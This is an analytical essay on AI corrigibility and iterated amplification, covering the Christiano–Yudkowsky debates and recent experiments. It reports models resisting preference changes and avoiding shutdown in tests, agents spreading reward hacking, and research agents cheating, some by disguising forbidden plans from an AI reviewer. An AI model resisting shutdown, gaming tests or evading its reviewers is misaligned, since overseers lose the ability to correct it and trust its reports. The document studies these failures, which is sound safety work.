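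Christiano was more worried about an AI that accepts correction only as a means to some long-term goal. If it is even slightly wrong about people's long-term values, it becomes their adversary and stops accepting correction. This is a strong argument against giving a first superintelligence an ambitious goal like CEV, and Yudkowsky had also come to oppose doing that.

Christiano thought that an agent that is only roughly corrigible should become more so over time. Even if it misunderstands the overseer's preferences, it knows the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected, and it will want any successors it builds to share the overseer's actual preferences instead of its distorted version. He called this a "broad basin of attraction" and compared it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He accepted that some small changes to a mind could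 still stop it from correcting itself in this way, so designers would have to choose a kind of agent for which such changes were unlikely.

Christiano also conceded that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, its corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of robustness, in which a system that behaves well on familiar inputs behaves badly on unfamiliar ones. Learned corrigibility therefore can't adequately protect against those failures. This is a large concession because people want corrigibility mostly as a safeguard for when training goes wrong, and it might fail in those cases. Christiano's preferred remedy was adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the system misbehave and trains it on them.

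### A superintelligence that thinks 51 is prime

Arbital described relying on trained-in corrigibility as "unnerving", because an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle when it becomes more intelligent and do something extreme. Christiano doubted this because he expected training to build corrigibility into the way the AI reasons, rather than give it an explicit principle that it could reconsider.

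The following year, in a discussion of Christiano's research agenda, Yudkowsky answered that deference is "anti-natural". He accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thought training on examples labelled by people was very unlikely to find it. He compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that is brilliant at everything else but believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). It would keep the belief even when this put it at a disadvantage, and would never learn to work around it. He thought such a mind could exist, but anyone trying to train one would be working against nearly everything else it learned.

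Yudkowsky also gave the example of people who defer to aliens who eat babies. He could imagine a person of ordinary intelligence deferring in this way after the right upbringing. But if that person became vastly more intelligent and could rewrite their own mind, he expected their own ways of thinking to override the deference.

Yudkowsky also compared deference to a strict religious upbringing, and expected the believer's way of reasoning to break down if their intelligence kept growing. A later commenter agreed that better reasoning destroys a value based on a factual mistake, but replied that a wish to let other people run their own lives needn't be based on one. The same reply works against the comparison with 51, which involves an arithmetic mistake. So these comparisons illustrate Yudkowsky's view but add little support for it. His case has to rest on his claim that almost any detailed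 way of thinking leads away from deference, which is close to the 2015 argument about incentives.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation would remain so in a new one. His own plan didn't depend on that. He intended to keep training the system on the situations it encountered, while searching for any input that could make it fail catastrophically. He wanted to know how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. He agreed that it was tricky to combine agents into a stronger one without making it incorrigible, and thought this might be about half of their disagreement.

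Another participant suspected that the broad basin contains AIs that only seem corrigible. Such an AI might spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on watching for a chance to rebel. Christiano answered that this AI was never in the basin. The basin therefore gives no protection against an AI that starts out deceptive. If his argument works, small errors can't gradually add up to rebellion. Rebellion would have to be a distinct event, which researchers could try to provoke in tests or detect by looking inside the model. He left open whether they could do this well enough.

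### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) proposed giving an AI no goal except corrigibility, which means keeping a chosen person, its principal, able to understand, correct and control it. Max Harms works at MIRI and shares much of its pessimism. The agent in the shutdown model resists being shut down because it has other work to protect, which an AI whose only goal is corrigibility would not have.

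This goal is stricter than ordinary helpfulness. If the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, it shouldn't donate the good cans to a food bank, because that would serve some other value. An AI that refuses the principal's request for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails by this standard. How much good or harm the AI does therefore depends heavily on who the principal is.

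In *0. CAST* (2024), Harms had already argued that corrigibility was a better target than either full alignment with human values or satisfying people's local preferences. He rejected Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge from satisfying local preferences. Someone in a hurry, for instance, may just want the job done and be annoyed by an assistant that stops to explain which steps can't be undone. Christiano had explained in an earlier discussion that he meant short-term preferences on reflection, because people often can't tell whether they are still in control. This partly answers the objection, but it means the AI has to do some extrapolating after all, and its corrigibility is only as good as its guess about what the person would think on reflection.

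Potham and Harms also suspect that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, and they proposed testing this on models of increasing size. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, and he called his own approach "extremely dangerous". He has also found that his mathematical definition of corrigibility would give an agent reason to ruin the universe. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubted that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligence behave better.

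### Evidence from current models

MIRI's 2025 notes give a more concrete reason for thinking corrigibility is anti-natural. An AI learns to solve hard problems by finding ways around obstacles, and its programmers' safeguards are obstacles too. The notes also mention a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that MIRI had been predicting this for over a decade.

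A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* accused MIRI of counting such results as evidence when they fit its theory, but saying the theory is only about superintelligence when they don't. Follow-up work had found that other models about as capable as Claude 3 Opus didn't behave the same way, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't produce the resistance. Another commenter reasonably replied that greater capability might make such behaviour possible without making it inevitable, which is a weaker claim than MIRI's.

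The evidence on shutdown is also mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models, so confusion about the instructions probably caused much of it. A Palisade employee objected that confusion doesn't explain why resistance increased when the same instructions came from the developer instead of the user.

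Some of MIRI's defenders argue that good behaviour in such tests proves little, because recent models can tell when they are being tested. If so, bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test also proves little. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The 2015 argument doesn't require a hidden goal, since an agent can resist shutdown just to finish its task. No one stepped in to correct the models during those runs, so the incidents don't show whether the models would have accepted correction.

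## Whether alignment survives when weak agents are combined into stronger ones

An overseer can only guide an AI whose actions it can judge, so in Christiano's approach the overseer has to get smarter as the AI does. He proposes to produce such an overseer through iterated distillation and amplification.

The loop starts with an agent, A₀, that is less capable than a person but behaves well. In the amplification step, many copies of A₀ work on a question that is too hard for one of them. Suppose the question is whether a city should build a bridge. One copy splits it into questions about traffic, cost and the riverbed, other copies split those further, and the answers come back up until the first copy can put them together. This team is slow and expensive. In the distillation step, the designers therefore train a single new agent to imitate the team, and then they start again with copies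 of the new agent:

A₁ = Distill(Amplify(A₀)), A₂ = Distill(Amplify(A₁)), and so on.

Christiano's model for combining weak agents into stronger ones was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network would have picked alone, and the network learned to imitate the search.

At every round, the team must do better than a single copy on the tasks that come up, at least on average, and no agent may ever fail catastrophically. Christiano counted a failure as catastrophic if people couldn't recover from it even when it happened in a laboratory. To prevent such failures, the team also oversees the agent in training, and Christiano imagined the team spending about half its effort looking for inputs that would make that agent misbehave.

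A commenter objected that a team might be good at finding flaws in agents on average and still miss the flaws in the one agent that mattered. Christiano answered that the team faces the same question about the current agent repeatedly, so if it kept missing the flaws, its average would be bad too. His answer holds only if the team can still check the agents as they get smarter.

Yudkowsky thought Go was a misleading model for amplification because its rules determine who won, so each round of training has an outside standard. He argued that without one, a system run for longer only settles into its own opinion. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

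### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In 2018, Yudkowsky published a long list of objections to the scheme, with Christiano's replies inserted. He began with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. As he understood the scheme, each worker would live for one day and pass messages to others, and none would know the overall plan. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

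The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined an English speaker in a room following written rules to produce fluent Chinese. Searle concluded that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese, because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky concluded instead that the room can understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't, in which case that person can't use it to order the meal they want. In the same way, kind and honest workers could operate a machine without any of their kindness affecting what it does.

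Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He couldn't see how a team of workers who each start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening would invent it. He wasn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent the wheel. The team might manage it by running the code of a much smarter AI that they didn't understand, but then they couldn't tell whether that AI was using the method for good or evil.

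Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", so he wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can split up difficult thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. His position is more defensible than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but someone still has to recognise harmful optimisation in a system that no worker sees as a whole.

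Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about one kind of harmful optimisation. Yudkowsky expected that if the team searched for whatever its workers would approve of, and the search was much smarter than the workers, it would hack them. Christiano accepted this and said that they would then be "back to square one". This is the same problem as Hugh and the fake test result, but with a more powerful Arthur.

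### Imitating people

Yudkowsky was most interested in the scheme's use of imitation. An exact copy of a good person's behaviour is as good as that person's behaviour, which isn't true of a machine trained to win the person's approval. But he thought imitating people exactly was harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be dangerously capable, and its designers would have to make it safe before they could start the loop. An imitation that merely fools human judges is easier to build, but it could have any harmful property the judges can't detect.

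Christiano had once suggested training about a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and checking them against real people whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky tried to work out how many checks this would take. If a dishonest predictor shifts only one millionth of its probability to harmful messages, each check multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by about 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million checks, the odds have fallen only to (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37 of their starting value, and it takes about seven million to reduce them to a thousandth. Each check requires a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that clever mathematics could reduce this enormously, but he had become pessimistic about the method anyway. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was almost totally doomed.

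Christiano didn't rely on exact imitation. The imitations would make many mistakes, but if they did no harmful optimisation, the mistakes would make them less competent without making them hostile.

In 2022, a commenter on Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* argued that progress in language modelling had made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse. The commenter said that models could already imitate people inexactly and broadly agree with them about what one should do, and that they looked likely to do useful work long before they were dangerous. The commenter thought these qualities would probably survive when many models worked together, though this wasn't clear.

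Soares conceded only a little. He didn't think good behaviour in weak systems is much evidence of how strong ones will behave, and he still doubted that harmless reasoners could divide the hardest thinking among themselves. He also said he would be surprised if language models ended up programming something as complex as Twitter by themselves. They have since come much closer to doing this, as the research agents described below show. But their developers also train them to produce work that people rate highly, so their good behaviour doesn't come only from the people they imitate.

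### A Rubik's Cube program with a hidden transmitter

Yudkowsky called another difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can test the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI accordingly. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. A careless developer can train on the easy test and move ahead, while a careful one has to solve a new problem first. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to developing a safe system.

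Exact imitation would avoid the problem, since an exact imitation of a person who wouldn't hide a transmitter wouldn't hide one either. Christiano had given up exact imitation, so he offered two other techniques. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer judges a weaker agent's actions with insight into how the agent chose them. For example, the agent might share parts of its network with a second system that explains its reasoning. In the cube example, the overseer could then see why the program accesses the memory as it does. The second is either adversarial training, which he also proposed as a remedy for failures of learned corrigibility, or a proof that the agent will never do anything terrible.

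Christiano considered both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. The team from the amplification step is supposed to be the smarter overseer. If amplification fails, informed oversight lacks the overseer it needs, and if oversight fails, the next round may start with an agent that hides something.

### Squiggles and strange recursion

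Yudkowsky returned to these points later in 2018, in the discussion where he called deference "anti-natural". He expected trained systems to be full of "squiggles", places where the system doesn't do what its designers meant even though the input looks ordinary. Image classifiers already had them, since a change too small for a person to notice could make one mislabel a picture. A powerful AI's own actions create unusual situations, so he expected it to run into its squiggles often. He didn't think more computing power would remove them.

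Christiano expected continued training to correct ordinary errors as they appeared, so that only an error that disabled the correction process would be fatal. He hoped a system could stay well clear of any action that might disable correction without losing much ability. Another participant doubted that anyone could separate fatal errors from ordinary ones so neatly. If people use AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision. A vote among copies of a system protects against independent mistakes, but not against a flaw the copies share.

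Yudkowsky also doubted the recursive approach of building strong agents from weak ones. He argued that nobody gets an aeroplane by combining birds into platforms and platforms into larger platforms, because combining them is no substitute for understanding aerodynamics. He thought that anyone who could check each small step of reasoning, and know that the steps added up to a safe intelligence, could build that intelligence directly. An overseer also can't read some of the important steps. A person who learns Go by playing it acquires an intuition that they can't fully put into words, so an overseer who reads their reasoning will miss it.

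In an earlier exchange, Christiano said he expected recursion to help because the gap between the overseer and the system it trains is always small. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Yudkowsky objected to the start of the chain. He thought someone with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years, so the first agent would already have to be very smart, with only ordinary training to make it safe. Christiano answered that the first agent would be weaker than a human and similar to existing systems. The comparison with birds and aeroplanes doesn't settle this disagreement, because AlphaGo Zero became a superb player by imitating slightly better versions of itself, although it had the rules of Go to determine who won each game.

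Christiano compared alignment to cryptography, where programmers work hard to get a library right and can then keep up with faster computers by using larger keys. He put the chance that alignment scales in this way at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it doesn't. These estimates are closer than the argument suggests, since Christiano's allows an almost two in three chance that alignment needs continual repairs. He said that even complete agreement on this point wouldn't bring him close to MIRI's position.

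### Cheating in teams of agents

There is now good evidence that agents that behave well alone can behave badly together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code failed. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, he varied what the agents could see of each other's work.

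Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This supports Yudkowsky's first objection, which Christiano had already accepted, and partly supports Christiano's explanation. One sentence telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. That looks like a specific pressure designers could remove. But cheating also spread through the large networks, where nothing was labelled "accepted", although the agents could still see the faulty test and try to pass it.

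Cheating that spreads between agents weakens any scheme that relies on copies to correct each other. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, a majority cheats only about 1.4% of the time. If they imitate each other's cheating, most of that protection disappears.

Vaid's results on oversight are mixed. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed cheat also cheated. The reviewer spotted bad work easily, but the work was mistakenly left where other agents could read it. Short-lived workers, like those in Christiano's scheme, might help. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and continued the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents who received only written notes did so 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents who saw no cheat in their first problem.

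Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. He also didn't train new agents on the teams' work, so his experiments correspond to amplification without distillation. He left open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting damage if it got into training data, which is the most important question for Christiano's loop.

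### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Christiano's argument about small gaps now has a rough test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) mainly used teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and shared results for up to 48 hours. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

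In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can improve a somewhat stronger one when it has a good way to measure the result. In Christiano's arrangement, by contrast, the overseer is a combined system smarter than the agent it trains.

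The experiment doesn't address the X-and-only-X problem, because a lower deception score is weak evidence about behaviour that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues also caught their research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the disguised plans came near the top of the rankings. The count of 39 includes only cheating that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed.

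*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a chain of such steps could fail even if no agent sabotages it. One generation of AI helps align the next, and its research looks convincing but contains a systematic error that neither the people nor the AI notice. Everyone then moves on to the next generation with false confidence. Good benchmarks reduce this danger, but much safety research has none, so an overseer has to judge it on its merits.

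Current models are poor at predicting which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and nearly all the others scored close to chance. The estimate for human experts was 77%, but Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs where one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

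*TASTE* tested single models, so a well-organised team of models might do better. Christiano considered "think longer" the most important general kind of amplification, and more reasoning raised Fable 5's result from 48% to 60%. Of the five models, only Fable 5 improved with extra reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. A commenter objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 used little text and no web search.
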